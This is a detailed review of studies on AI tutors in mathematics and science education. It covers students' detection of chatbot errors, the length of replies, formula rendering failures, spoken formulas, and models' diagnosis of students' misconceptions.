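Interviews and surveys showed why so few people checked. Some compared the chatbot's reply with what they already knew and checked further only if they found a conflict. That works for someone who knows the subject, but a beginner has little to compare the reply with, or has a misconception that it may happen to match. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did, partly because it wrote fluently and confidently. Participants who trusted it less reported its errors more often. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested shorter and less certain replies in a later experiment.

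The errors affected some participants more than others. People with little experience of chatbots and people whose first language was not English were less likely to report errors. Practice scores fell further among people who knew little statistics and among women than among other participants. Li suggests keeping chatbots away from students who are new to a concept and introducing them later, for example when the class is preparing for a test. This would protect beginners from errors, but beginners also have the most questions.

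The study was quasi-experimental, meaning without full random assignment, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. They probably don't explain all of it, because the gap is about 35 points. Some participants may also have noticed errors without pressing the button, so the 15% figure may underestimate how many errors they noticed.

Practice accuracy, such as a homework score earned with a tutor's help, is also a poor measure of lasting learning. A student who copies a wrong formula without thinking will get the problem wrong, as will one who believes the formula, but only the second is likely to use it again next month. An unassisted test some weeks later would distinguish the two. Li and colleagues do report that undetected errors harmed learning outcomes and lowered self-efficacy, people's confidence in their ability to do the work. A student who gets problem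 after problem wrong because of the tutor may conclude that they are bad at statistics.

The results also don't show how much damage a normal tutor does, because the researchers planted the errors where they would matter. If an error lowers scores by 35 points on the problems it affects, and it affects one problem in 100, the average score falls by only about a third of a point. A drop that small would be hard to notice in a class average, even though a few students had learned something false.

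Students check so little that they are a weak safeguard. Suppose again that 1% of messages contain an error and that the student catches 15% of the errors, so that 0.85% of messages contain an error the student misses. The chance of missing at least one error in a 20-message session is 1 − 0.9915²⁰ ≈ 16%, only slightly below the 18% chance that the session contains an error.

### Which errors students notice

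*Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examined feedback that GPT-4 wrote for students on a mock exam in introductory statistics at the University of Munich. GPT-4 received each question, the correct answer, the marking guidelines and the student's answer. Two of the researchers checked all 2,389 pieces of feedback that 70 students received and found errors in 167 of them, or 7%. They used a strict standard, counting anything that might mislead a first-semester student as an error.

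Knowing the right answer did not prevent these errors, because the model still had to explain what the student had done:

| What went wrong | Pieces of feedback | What might give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Quartiles judged against an earlier table | 34 | The numbers don't match the table in the question |
| A yes-or-no variable treated as a count | 30 | Only knowing how to interpret the coefficient |
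| The formula from one method shown with the explanation of another | 14 | The explanation doesn't fit the formula |
| "0.3021 euros" rejected in favor of "30 cents" | 10 | The two amounts are practically the same |
| Ordered categories described as unordered | 8 | Only knowing the difference |

Herklotz and colleagues divide the errors by their likely effect. A student whose answer of 0.3021 euros is rejected will probably see that the rejection is silly and be annoyed, though an unsure student may start to doubt a correct answer. False or incomplete explanations in convincing language are more worrying, because nothing prompts the student to question them.

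GPT-4's misreading of the yes-or-no variable shows how a plausible but wrong explanation does harm. The variable recorded whether a household had children, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If its coefficient in a regression of vacation spending is −200 euros, households with children spend 200 euros less than households without, however many children they have. GPT-4 treated the variable as the number of children, which would make the difference 200 euros per child, or 600 euros for a family with three. This reading sounds just as reasonable, and it would be correct if the variable counted children.

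Students who answered a question wrongly also received less accurate feedback. Feedback on wrong answers accounted for 137 of the 167 errors, and about 11% of it contained an error, compared with less than 3% of the feedback on right answers. Together with Li and colleagues' results, this suggests that weaker students both meet more errors and lose more from each one. Herklotz and colleagues did not test which errors the students noticed, but in an end-of-course survey 93% rated the feedback as useful.

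*Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (Maus, Kieser and colleagues, 2025) compared students' opinions of feedback with its actual quality. The researchers built a practice tool for entrants to the German Physics Olympiad, a competition for secondary school students. A student submitted a solution, received feedback from GPT-4o, revised it and received feedback again. To keep the model accurate, the researchers gave it a checklist for each problem of the concepts, assumptions, formulas and steps in an expert solution.

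The feedback still contained errors in physics or mathematics in 13 of 64 cases (20%). They ranged from slips in calculation to wrong physics concepts and the rejection of valid approaches. The students rated the correctness of the feedback at 4.4 out of 5 on average, and only two of them pointed out errors in their written comments. On the most popular problem, the 27 students who received correct feedback rated its correctness at 4.3, and the 9 who received faulty feedback rated it at 4.0. A real difference could have gone undetected with so few students, but the ratings would be of little use for finding faulty feedback.

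In one of the errors that a student did catch, the system marked the student's correct approach as wrong. The student had chosen unusual directions for the coordinate axes, and responded by rating the feedback 1 out of 5 and explaining the choice. People seem to notice an error more readily when it contradicts something they have worked out for themselves. If so, students who try a problem before asking for help are better protected than those who ask first.

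The accounts that Shoufan and Esmaeil collected fit this. A little over half of the comments on how students recognize a false answer described an impression, most often that the answer seemed illogical or unexpected. The rest described checking, usually against lecture slides, a book or another source, or by running the code. Some students asked the same model again or asked how confident it was, which is a weak check if the model repeats its errors. However, these students could describe only the errors they had found, and many came from programming, where faulty code often fails when run, a warning that students don't get from a false explanation of acceleration.

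Students miss errors even when finding them is the assignment. *VArsity* (2025) describes a power engineering course in which 30 students looked for three errors in a solution by OpenAI's o1 model. Eleven found all three, seven found none, and the class as a whole found 56% of the errors. One student solved the problem first, got the same wrong answer as the model and did not know how to continue.

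Students who reject a tutor's wrong answer may also fail to find the right one. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school eight math puzzles meant for seventh and eighth graders. Each puzzle came with a solution from ChatGPT, and half of the solutions were wrong. The students accepted the wrong solutions 52% of the time, rejected them but chose another wrong answer 33% of the time, and chose the right answer only 15% of the time. When they rejected a wrong solution, they were right about a third of the time, not much better than guessing among the four remaining options.

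There is some evidence that noticing errors can help students learn. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners working on 12 math problems to receive no feedback or feedback that was always correct, wrong half the time or always wrong. Learners whose feedback was always correct gained significantly more than those who received none, as did learners whose feedback was always wrong. Those who received only wrong feedback were more confused and spent longer on the problems. The researchers suggest that these learners detected the errors and thought harder as a result.

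Errors can still do harm. The test used the same questions before and after the lesson, so it measured progress on those questions and not whether learners could solve new ones. Learners whose feedback was wrong half the time did not show a significant gain, and their situation is closer to that of a student with an unreliable tutor. A student whose tutor is always wrong soon has reason to check everything, but if only one message in a hundred is wrong, the correct ones give the student reason to trust the next.

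### Whether a warning helps

Many chatbots warn users that they can make mistakes. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, tested a similar warning on 252 seventh graders in Tokyo who were practicing systems of linear equations. A cartoon fox called Maddox gave hints and feedback. Some students, chosen at random, read that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about the guidance. The others read only that they should pay careful attention to Maddox's messages.

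Students who saw the warning averaged 1.09 hint requests per step, compared with 0.75 for the others. Their error rate and the time they spent on each step did not differ significantly. People had written all of Maddox's messages in advance, without errors, so the experiment couldn't show whether a warning helps students catch errors. It's also unclear why students would ask for more hints from a source they had just been warned about. They may have wanted to check one hint against the next, or the warning may have made them less sure of themselves. A test of learning might have helped settle this, but class cancellations kept many students from taking the final test, and the researchers did not report the results.

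General warnings have done little to help people who are given wrong advice. Half of Puppart and Aru's students first read a short text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it. They accepted 49% of the wrong solutions, compared with 56% for the others, a difference that may be due to chance in such a small group. But they also rejected 37% of the correct solutions, compared with 19%. The text seems to have made them more suspicious without making them better at telling good solutions from bad. TRR 318, a German research center, reports a similar result from its members Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, who gave people faulty AI advice on classifying images. Urging them to be skeptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

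Practice may work better than a warning. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), students at a French middle school took a two-hour workshop where they discussed common faults in AI answers and practiced judging answers and improving prompts. Two days later, these students and a comparison group solved science problems with a chatbot. Some of the prompts the researchers suggested left out important information, so they tended to produce vague or incomplete answers. After using such a prompt, workshop students asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other group. The workshop students also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately.

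The study compared whole classes instead of assigning the 116 students at random, and it tested them only two days after the workshop. The weak answers it used were mostly vague or incomplete, and a student can notice without knowing the science that such an answer doesn't settle the question. To detect a clear, complete but false explanation, students would need to check facts against other sources, which the workshop did not teach.

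## The length and formatting of a tutor's answers

A tutor's correct reply can still be hard to use if it is too long for a beginner to follow or if the software displays a formula incorrectly.

Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *EduWild*, studied 900 conversations that people, mostly students, had with 35 chatbots set up by college teachers. The median student message was nine words long, and the median chatbot message was 141. An LLM judge found that the chatbot gave too much content at once in 27% of the conversations. In 21%, it asked several questions in one message and the student answered at most one. Only 11% of conversations had both problems, so a chatbot that gives less content at once may still ask too many questions. The judge's labels agreed well with human labels on a sample of 45 conversations. However, only four of the 35 chatbots were for science, technology, engineering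 or mathematics, where the rates could be different.

### Why tutors write so much

LLM tutors also write more than human tutors. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) compared replies from LLMs and expert human tutors to the same student errors in 296 mathematics dialogues. The seven LLMs, all from 2024 or earlier, wrote substantially longer replies, which were also harder to read according to a formula based on word and sentence length.

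Part of the reason is the way companies train the models. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. It usually gives each answer a score r, so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Suppose people choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time because it looks more thorough. The longer answer then scores ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher. Further training pushes the LLM toward higher-scoring answers, so the raters' slight preference can lead it to write longer answers consistently.

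Users may also like answers that a teacher wouldn't recommend. In *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*, by Google's LearnLM team (2025), educators played students and talked to two models in turn. As students, they ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equally for helping them reach their learning goals. Experts who read the same conversations preferred Gemini, and the feedback on the other models included complaints about direct solutions and "exhaustive responses". One educator wrote of ChatGPT-4o: "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it." Google was testing its own model, so the ranking deserves some caution. But if students' preferences differ from teachers' in this way, training on users' ratings will probably favor replies that a teacher would shorten.

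Vague questions make replies longer too. A student who writes "I don't get this" about a block on a slope might be stuck on the components of gravity, on friction or on why the normal force isn't mg. A tutor that explains all three will probably give the explanation the student needs, along with two others. It could instead ask which part is unclear, but that delays the help.

A model may also write more when it is uncertain. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) found that four models were more uncertain when their answers were longer. When a model was uncertain, no informative first word stood out, so it tended to start with something safe, such as a repetition of the question, and then needed more words to finish the sentence. The uncertainty rose sharply at only about three tokens, so the result concerns very short answers, and a student can't take a long explanation as a sign that the tutor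 is guessing.

*Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had people with teaching experience compare an LLM tutor with a human one on grade-school word problems, without knowing which was which. They rated the LLM higher on conciseness, engagement, empathy and scaffolding. These ratings don't necessarily contradict Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, who counted words, because a longer reply that gets to the point may seem more concise than a shorter one that doesn't. The tutor's instructions also matter, since a developer can tell it to be brief.

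### What length costs a beginner

Working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, has room for only a few new items. Suppose a student asks why 3(x − 4) isn't 3x − 4, and the tutor names the distributive law, draws an area model, expands the bracket, shows that dividing by 3 first also works and checks the answer. All of this is correct, and someone who already understands brackets will recognize one familiar idea shown in several ways. But the student who asked has to follow five new things while keeping the original equation in mind.

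Cutting words can also make a reply harder to follow. Worden and Heffernan (2026) point out in *Scaling, Demonstrating and Personalizing* that a step-by-step explanation reduces the student's mental effort, and that it helps students with little knowledge of the topic more than stronger ones. If the tutor skips from 3(x − 4) = 18 to x = 10, a beginner has to work out the missing steps. The best reply for a beginner probably explains one idea fully and leaves out the others.

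Length also affects whether people catch errors. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 working adults to judge ChatGPT's answers to 15 questions about verbal reasoning. In seven of the answers, the researchers had made the conclusion wrong but left the reasoning before it intact. The estimated chance of catching the error was 25% for short answers, 54% for medium ones and 31% for long ones.

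Readers of a short answer may see too little reasoning to compare with the conclusion, while readers of a long one may miss the contradiction. The "long" answers had at most 150 words, about the length of a typical chatbot message in EduWild. There were only seven wrong answers, two or three of each length, so the pattern may come from the particular questions. The study also didn't involve students or mathematics.

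### Tests of shorter and less certain replies

The most relevant test for tutoring is in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, in which Li and colleagues made a chatbot for learning science and mathematics less verbose or had it always express uncertainty. In their earlier study, learners had reported few of the chatbot's errors.

The less verbose chatbot made learners better at detecting errors that involved logical fallacies, where the conclusion doesn't follow from the reasons given. This is consistent with extra text making such gaps in reasoning harder to see. Shorter replies seem less likely to help with a false fact stated on its own, because readers can't detect it by comparing parts of the reply. They could check it in a textbook or with a web search, but learners given shorter replies didn't use such resources more than those given longer ones.

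When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, learners adopted fewer of its incorrect responses, but the effects on learning were mixed. Li and colleagues conclude that learners need a more credible signal and need to stay engaged when they stop relying on the chatbot. Learners who dismiss the chatbot avoid its errors but also lose its correct help. Like the earlier study, this one was only quasi-experimental.

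A constant warning has an obvious weakness, which a simple calculation shows. Suppose that 10% of a tutor's answers are wrong. If every answer comes with "I'm not sure about this", an answer with the warning still has a 10% chance of being wrong, so the student learns nothing about which answers to check. If the tutor instead attached the warning to 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, the chance that an answer with a warning was wrong would be

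(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10) ≈ 0.47.

For an answer without a warning, it would be only about 2%. A study described by UC Irvine (2025) found that people generally overestimate the accuracy of LLMs, and that expressions of uncertainty can help them judge it better. But a tutor can use such expressions selectively only if it can detect when it is likely to be wrong. A model that misreads a diagram the same way every time may give no sign of doubt.

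Worden and Heffernan tested the length of feedback in a classroom experiment with 322 students of 11 teachers. The students wrote short answers to open-ended math problems, and GPT-4o gave feedback that was short, long or affective, meaning that it addressed the student's feelings and effort. A fourth kind came from a model trained further on feedback written by teachers. Each student received different kinds of feedback at different times (a crossover design), which reduces the effect of differences between students on the results.

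Only the affective feedback consistently helped students, both on the next problem and on somewhat later ones. The other kinds helped little or did harm. Worden and Heffernan attribute this to feedback that gave away too much and left students less to work out. They had not expected affective feedback to help, because researchers generally think students on such platforms ignore emotional support. Their summary doesn't give the size of the effects, but the results suggest that shortening feedback is not enough, since a single short line can give away the answer.

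In *It's Complicated*, a study of a live web development course, Mihaylova (2026) found that students who received longer LLM feedback took longer to resubmit their work and were less likely to be correct on the next submission. But worse work probably gets longer feedback, because it has more to correct. Mihaylova therefore doesn't claim that the length caused these results, and proposes experiments that limit message length.

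Developers can shorten replies fairly easily. Liu and colleagues added instructions to ten of the teachers' chatbots, telling them, among other things, to give the needed answer or next step first and to answer broad requests in about 180–300 words. They then randomly assigned 200 college students to use either the original or the changed chatbots while playing the intended users. The share of conversations with too much content fell from 40% to 8%, and the share with too many questions from 28% to 1%.

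However, the share in which the chatbot gave a full solution before the student had tried the problem rose from 6% to 10%. With 100 students in each group, the rise may be due to chance, but Liu and colleagues think that telling a chatbot not to ask too many questions may lead it to answer sooner. They didn't measure learning, so the experiment shows only that instructions can make replies more manageable.

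### From LaTeX source to the screen

A formula passes through several programs before the student sees it:

1. The model writes the formula in LaTeX, for example `\frac{1}{2}mv^2` for the kinetic energy ½mv².
2. It marks the start and end of the formula with delimiters, such as a dollar sign on each side or the pair `\(` and `\)`.
3. A parser reads the whole reply as Markdown, a simple code for text formatting in which `**force**` means bold and a hyphen at the start of a line makes a bullet point. The parser has to recognize the formulas and leave them alone.
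4. A math renderer, such as KaTeX or MathJax, converts the LaTeX between the delimiters into arranged symbols, and the browser draws them.

Formatting errors usually occur when one program misreads code meant for another. Suppose a tutor writes `A pen costs $2 and a pad costs $5.` in a word problem. A parser that accepts single dollar signs as delimiters will remove the signs and treat the text between them as a formula. The renderer sets letters in a formula as italic variables and ignores the spaces between them, so the student sees something like "A pen costs 2*andapadcosts*5."

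Some parsers avoid this by not ending a formula at a dollar sign that follows a space or comes just before a digit. The model can also put a backslash before the dollar sign in each price to mark it as ordinary text.

The other common delimiters can also fail. In Markdown, a backslash before a punctuation mark means the mark should appear as it is. If the Markdown parser reaches `\(x^2\)` before anything has identified it as a formula, it removes the backslashes, and the student sees (x^2) instead of x².

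### Failures that students can see and failures that they can't

Raw code on the screen is annoying, but it tells the student that something has gone wrong. The more dangerous failures leave a tidy line with a different meaning:

| What the model writes | How the software reads it | What the student sees |
|---|---|---|
| `2*3*4`, outside a formula | The asterisks mean italics | 234, with the 3 in italics |
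| `- 3x = 12`, alone on a line | The minus sign starts a bullet point | • 3x = 12 |
| `2^10`, inside a formula | Only the next character, 1, is the exponent | 2¹0 |

In the second row, the tutor's solution is x = −4, but the equation before it loses its minus sign on the screen and appears as 3x = 12. If the next line displays correctly, the student sees x = −4 and may conclude that they have misunderstood how to divide. If the student stops reading and solves the displayed equation, they get x = 4. A researcher who checks the model's stored text will find no mistake, because the minus sign is still there.

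Users have reported mathematical notation that disappears or visibly breaks. *Output rendering issue*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes replies in which numbers and variables disappeared, leaving only a double space. *ChatGPT fails applying wrong Latex formatting on Matrices 100% of times*, on OpenAI's forum, describes visibly broken matrices. One user explained that GPT-4o kept leaving out the command that opens a matrix.

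These posts show that the failures happen, but not how often. The user who started the OpenAI thread saw the problem every time, while another estimated that it affected about 5% of displayed formulas. People post about failures they notice, so unnoticed ones are probably missing from the forums.

There seems to be no published count of how often students in a class see a broken or altered formula. EduWild comes closest, with a category for replies that are cut off, empty or unreadable because of formatting. This category applied to at most 10% of the conversations, but few of the chatbots taught subjects that need many formulas, and the category doesn't cover formulas that look normal but are wrong.

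### Formulas inside structured output

A tutoring platform may need a reply in separate parts, such as a hint to show the student and a verdict to store. It then asks the model for JSON, a data format with labeled fields that software can read. JSON also uses the backslash as a special character, so the model has to double every backslash in its LaTeX. If it forgets, the result depends on the letter that follows:

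| What the model writes | How JSON reads it | What the student sees |
|---|---|---|
| `\sqrt{2}` | `\s` has no meaning, so the parser rejects the whole message | An error message or nothing |
| `\frac{1}{2}` | `\f` is an old page-break character, which leaves `rac{1}{2}` | rac12 |
| `E = h\nu` | `\n` is a line break, which leaves `u` | E = hu |

The last formula should be E = hν, which gives a photon's energy as Planck's constant h times its frequency ν. The renderer ignores the line break, so the student sees a neat formula with a u in place of ν and may mistake the u for a speed.

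Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Isn't Usable*, measured how much a required JSON format lowers models' performance on math problems. They asked for the reasoning in one field and the answer in another. An answer counted as usable only if it was correct and the software could read the JSON. On a set of harder problems, the researchers told Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, that it could write its answers in LaTeX. Only 47.4% of its replies were valid JSON, and only 8.5% were usable.

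An automatic system then rewrote the instructions and replaced LaTeX in the answers with plain text such as `3/4` and `sqrt(5)`. Valid replies rose to 77.9% and usable ones to 39.0%. Among valid replies, the usable share rose from about 18% to about 50%, so fewer rejected messages can't explain the whole improvement. The rest may come partly from avoiding errors that the parser doesn't report. The JSON standard defines the `\t` in `\times` as a tab, so a standard parser would accept the message and pass on a tab followed by "imes", although Galeone and colleagues say the parser rejects it. The new instructions may also have helped in other ways.

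Larger models can fail for simpler reasons. GPT-4o answered about 96% of grade-school problems correctly, but none of its answers were usable because it wrapped each one in Markdown code-block marks. After the system added an instruction to leave these out, 95% were usable. A developer would notice a failure that affects every reply and could remove the marks with a line of code, but a lost backslash in one formula out of several hundred could easily get through testing.

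Developers can also restrict the model to valid JSON while it writes. For the small models, this made replies 3.6 to 8.2 times slower, and fewer answers were usable than with the improved instructions. The restriction wouldn't prevent the error in E = hν either, because `\n` is valid JSON. The rates are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026, but they are relevant to tutoring products that use small models.

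### Formulas read aloud

Students who are blind or who listen while doing something else need formulas in words. The main difficulty is grouping. "One over x plus one" could mean 1/x + 1 or 1/(x + 1). When x is 1, the first equals 2 and the second equals ½. In print, the length of the fraction bar shows which is meant, but in speech the tutor has to say something like "one over the quantity x plus one" for the second.

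*How Well Can LLMs Verbalize Mathematical Formulas?* (Volbach and Schlippe, 2026) tested five LLMs on 120 formulas from six fields. Each model gave a simple reading, such as "Capital E equals m c squared", and an extended one that also names the quantities, such as energy and mass. The researchers scored the readings with BLEU, which measures how many runs of one to four words a text shares with reference versions. The models wrote these reference versions, and two experts corrected them.

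GPT-5.2 scored highest on simple readings, at 76%. The best score on extended readings was 37% when the models were given only the formula, and 49% when they were also given the surrounding article. Physics had the lowest average for extended readings. Parentheses and other grouping symbols accounted for 24–38% of the differences in wording, more than any other kind of notation. Many of these differences were harmless, such as "the quantity" in place of "open parenthesis", but a reading can be ambiguous if it omits where a group ends.

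BLEU measures how closely a reading's wording matches a reference, so a wrong reading can score higher than a correct one. If the only reference for x = −b/(2a), the axis of symmetry of a parabola, is "x equals minus b over two a", a reading that drops the word "minus" scores about 51%, while the correct reading "x is equal to negative b divided by two a" scores only about 10%. Volbach and Schlippe reduced this problem by using several references for most formulas, but they acknowledge that BLEU doesn't test whether a reading is correct or whether a listener could write the formula down from it.

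A screen reader, which reads a page aloud to blind users, can put a formula into words without an LLM if the page describes the formula's structure. The standard way to do this is MathML, a code that records which symbols belong in the top of a fraction, the bottom or an exponent. A listener can then move through the formula part by part, which is impossible with a plain image. All major browsers have been able to display MathML since 2023, according to Ginev, Miller and colleagues (2026), who work on converting LaTeX papers on the preprint site arXiv into accessible web pages.

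Structure alone doesn't determine how a symbol should be read aloud: x′ may be "x prime" or "the derivative of x". Ginev and colleagues warn that screen readers' default readings of specialized notation can be unreliable or confusing. MathML 4, a newer version of the standard, lets a page include the intended meaning or pronunciation, and its core vocabulary covers notation from secondary school and college.

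About 75% of the papers on arXiv convert without errors. A tutor's formulas should convert more often, since LaTeX written for the web is usually much simpler than LaTeX in research papers. But MathML can't restore a minus sign that an earlier program has removed, and a blind student can't see the layout that might make the loss look suspicious. Nobody seems to have measured how well students who use screen readers can follow an AI tutor's mathematics.

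## Finding mistakes in a student's reasoning

A tutor needs only the problem to solve it, but has to infer what a student was thinking to find out why the student got it wrong. The tutor often has only a line or two of working to infer this from, and more than one idea may fit.

### Several causes for one wrong answer

Suppose a student writes (−2)² = −4. Xu and Yu (2026), in *Probe Before You Preach*, describe two wrong rules that lead to this answer. A student may square the 2 and then put the minus sign back, or may think that an exponent means multiplication and work out −2 × 2. A student who understands exponents could also write −4 by a slip.

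Suppose that slips cause 20% of the cases of a particular wrong answer, and each of two wrong rules causes 40%. A tutor given only the problem and the answer can't name the cause correctly more than 40% of the time. A longer chain of reasoning doesn't raise this limit, because text generated from the problem and the answer alone adds no information about the student, as Xu and Yu prove. To do better, the tutor needs the student's earlier work, written steps or answer to another question.

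The other question needs some care:

| Question | Correct answer | Minus sign put back after squaring or cubing | Exponent treated as multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2)² | 4 | −4 | −4 |
| (−2)³ | −8 | −8 | −6 |
| (−3)² | 9 | −9 | −6 |

The cube is a poor follow-up question because a student who misplaces the minus sign will still get it right, whereas (−3)² gives a different answer in every case. Xu and Yu have not tried their method with students, who may not apply the same rule twice.

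A model can be good at mathematics and still fail to follow a student's mistaken reasoning. Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, gave models a faulty solution with its final answer hidden and told them to continue the student's logic without correcting it. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the student's wrong answer in 21.6% of cases and the correct answer in 70.4%. A small Llama model that the researchers had trained for the task reached the student's answer in 70.2%. An older GPT model had written the faulty solutions, so the rates might differ for real students' work.

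In one of their problems, Julia has a package of spoons, gets 5 more, uses 3 and has 12 left. The package held 10 spoons, but the student answered 4, perhaps by subtracting both 5 and 3 from 12. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 for reasoning that could lead a student to 4, it solved the problem correctly and then subtracted 6 from 10 without a good reason. A tutor that explained the error this way would be correcting a mistake the student probably didn't make.

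*MalruleLib* (2026) covers 101 documented wrong rules in mathematics. The nine models it tested were better at solving problems than at predicting the answer a student using a given wrong rule would reach. Their predictions improved when they also had the student's working, which is a reason for a tutor to ask for it.

Noticing an error and naming the misconception behind it also seem to be different skills. *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo et al., 2026) tested five small open models on both. Mistral-7B was the best at telling right replies from wrong ones in a mixed set, but the worst at naming misconceptions. The best model at naming them picked the right one from a list of 55 in 54.5% of cases. Conceptual misconceptions were the hardest to name.

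Lee and colleagues then had the models tutor simulated students, telling the tutor either the student's actual misconception or a deliberately wrong one. The students solved a later problem about as often in both cases. This suggests that giving a tutor the correct diagnosis isn't always enough to help the student, though larger models may make better use of it.

### Right answers from wrong rules

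A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. The rule is wrong, because the 6 in 16 stands for six and the 6 in 64 stands for sixty. Call the digits of the numerator a and b, and those of the denominator b and c. Crossing out b leaves a/c, so the rule works only if

(10a + b) / (10b + c) = a/c, which simplifies to c(9a + b) = 10ab.

A student who simplifies 16/64 by cancelling the 6s gets 1/4, which is correct. Apart from trivial cases such as 22/22, the only other two-digit fractions where cancelling the numerator's second digit with the denominator's first gives the right answer are 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. On 26/64, the same student would get 2/4, or 1/2, when the answer is 13/32. A tutor that checks only final answers will praise the work on 16/64, and the student will keep using the rule.

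*Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) studied 20,964 real student responses to 15 multiple-choice questions on Eedi. Students chose an answer and wrote a short explanation, and expert raters labeled the responses. About 60% of responses gave the right answer with sound reasoning, 38% gave a wrong answer with a visible misconception, and only 343 (1.6%) gave the right answer with flawed reasoning.

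Two questions produced 71% of those 343 cases. One was (−8) − (−5), where a student might get the correct answer, −3, by subtracting 5 from 8 and adding a minus sign because both numbers are negative. The same rule gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3. The other question asked for the missing number in A/10 = 9/15. Other questions of the same procedural type, such as 2y = 24, had hardly any such cases, so the numbers in a question matter more than its type.

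The researchers compared small models that they had trained on Eedi responses with general LLMs that received only instructions:

| Model | Wrong answers recognized | Flawed reasoning detected behind right answers | Sound reasoning accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small, trained on Eedi data | 98% | 57% | 95% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91% | 84% | 94% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 82% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 84% | 55% |

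T5-small appears to have learned the shortcut of treating a right answer as a sign of right reasoning. The smaller Llama model matched Gemini's detection rate but also rejected almost half of the sound explanations. The middle column is based on only 61 cases, so the true rate for Gemini could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 91%.

In a second test, on competition solutions written by a model, Gemini also did worse when the final answer was right, finding 83% of the reasoning errors compared with 93.5% when the answer was wrong. On the Eedi responses, letting Gemini reason for longer slightly lowered its overall accuracy.

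Students so rarely reach a right answer through flawed reasoning that when AI models look for such cases, false alarms outnumber real detections. This might also be true of Khan Academy's LLM judge. Imran and Bulathwela estimated that Gemini raises about four false alarms for each real case. Their follow-up, *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), tested Gemma 4 26B, an open model that can run on ordinary computers. It detected 84% of the real cases and wrongly reported a misconception in 18% of sound explanations. In 1,000 responses, that means about 13 real cases and 108 false alarms.

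The follow-up also tried two remedies. The first let models label a response "needs clarification" instead of giving a verdict, since the average explanation had only 16 words. Gemma put another 12% of the flawed cases in this category, and in most of those the human raters couldn't name a specific misconception either. The second was a mark scheme describing the expected reasoning. It cut Gemma's false reports of misconceptions from 25.4% to 18.0% but did not help it find more real ones.

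Imran and Bulathwela propose that a tutor respond to a doubtful case with another question, such as (−5) − (−8). They argue that a false alarm does little harm this way, because explaining one's reasoning is good practice anyway. That seems right for an occasional question, but Gemma would have questioned or flagged about 38% of the students whose reasoning was sound. The researchers had the model write follow-up questions for seven cases but haven't yet tried any with students. A simpler remedy is for whoever writes the problems to check whether a common error gives the right answer and, if so, change the numbers.

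### Valid steps rejected and wrong steps accepted

A tutor that compares a student's work with only one model solution may reject another valid method, even when the student's answer is right. For example, a student can find the speed at which a ball dropped from 20 meters hits the ground by using the equations of constant acceleration or by setting the lost potential energy equal to the gained kinetic energy.

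*Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest* (Yasir, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this in propositional logic, where students derive conclusions from statements joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". The subject suits such a test because a computer can list every valid next step in a proof. The researchers took 516 unfinished proofs from a university tutoring system and sorted next steps into three kinds. An optimal step brings the proof closer to its conclusion, a valid alternative follows from the rules but doesn't shorten the proof, and an incorrect step doesn't follow from the rules.

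Seven models wrote the steps while playing students and then judged steps while playing tutors. All seven were very good at recognizing optimal steps, with scores of 94–99% on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false ones. They did much worse on the rest:

| Model | Valid alternatives rejected | Incorrect steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 69% |
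| Mistral Large | 26% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39% | 29% |
| o3 | 41% | 30% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 55% | 28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 6% |

The models that rejected the fewest valid steps accepted the most incorrect ones. Some of this difference comes from how strict the models are, not how well they distinguish valid steps from incorrect ones. A model that rejected 30% of all steps at random would reject 30% of the valid ones and accept 70% of the incorrect ones, so its two error rates would add up to 100%. GPT-4.1's error rates add up to about 67%, which is clearly better than guessing. Llama's add up to about 98%, so it catches errors almost entirely because it rejects nearly every step, though its sample was small.

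Which model makes fewer errors depends on how many of the students' unexpected steps are valid. Suppose a class produces 100 such steps, of which 80 are valid. At the rates in the table, GPT-4.1 would misclassify about 37 of them and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 24. If only 50 were valid, GPT-4.1 would misclassify about 34 and Gemini about 42. The two kinds of error also do different harm, since a student whose valid step is rejected may abandon a good idea, while one who is praised for an invalid step may keep a bad rule.

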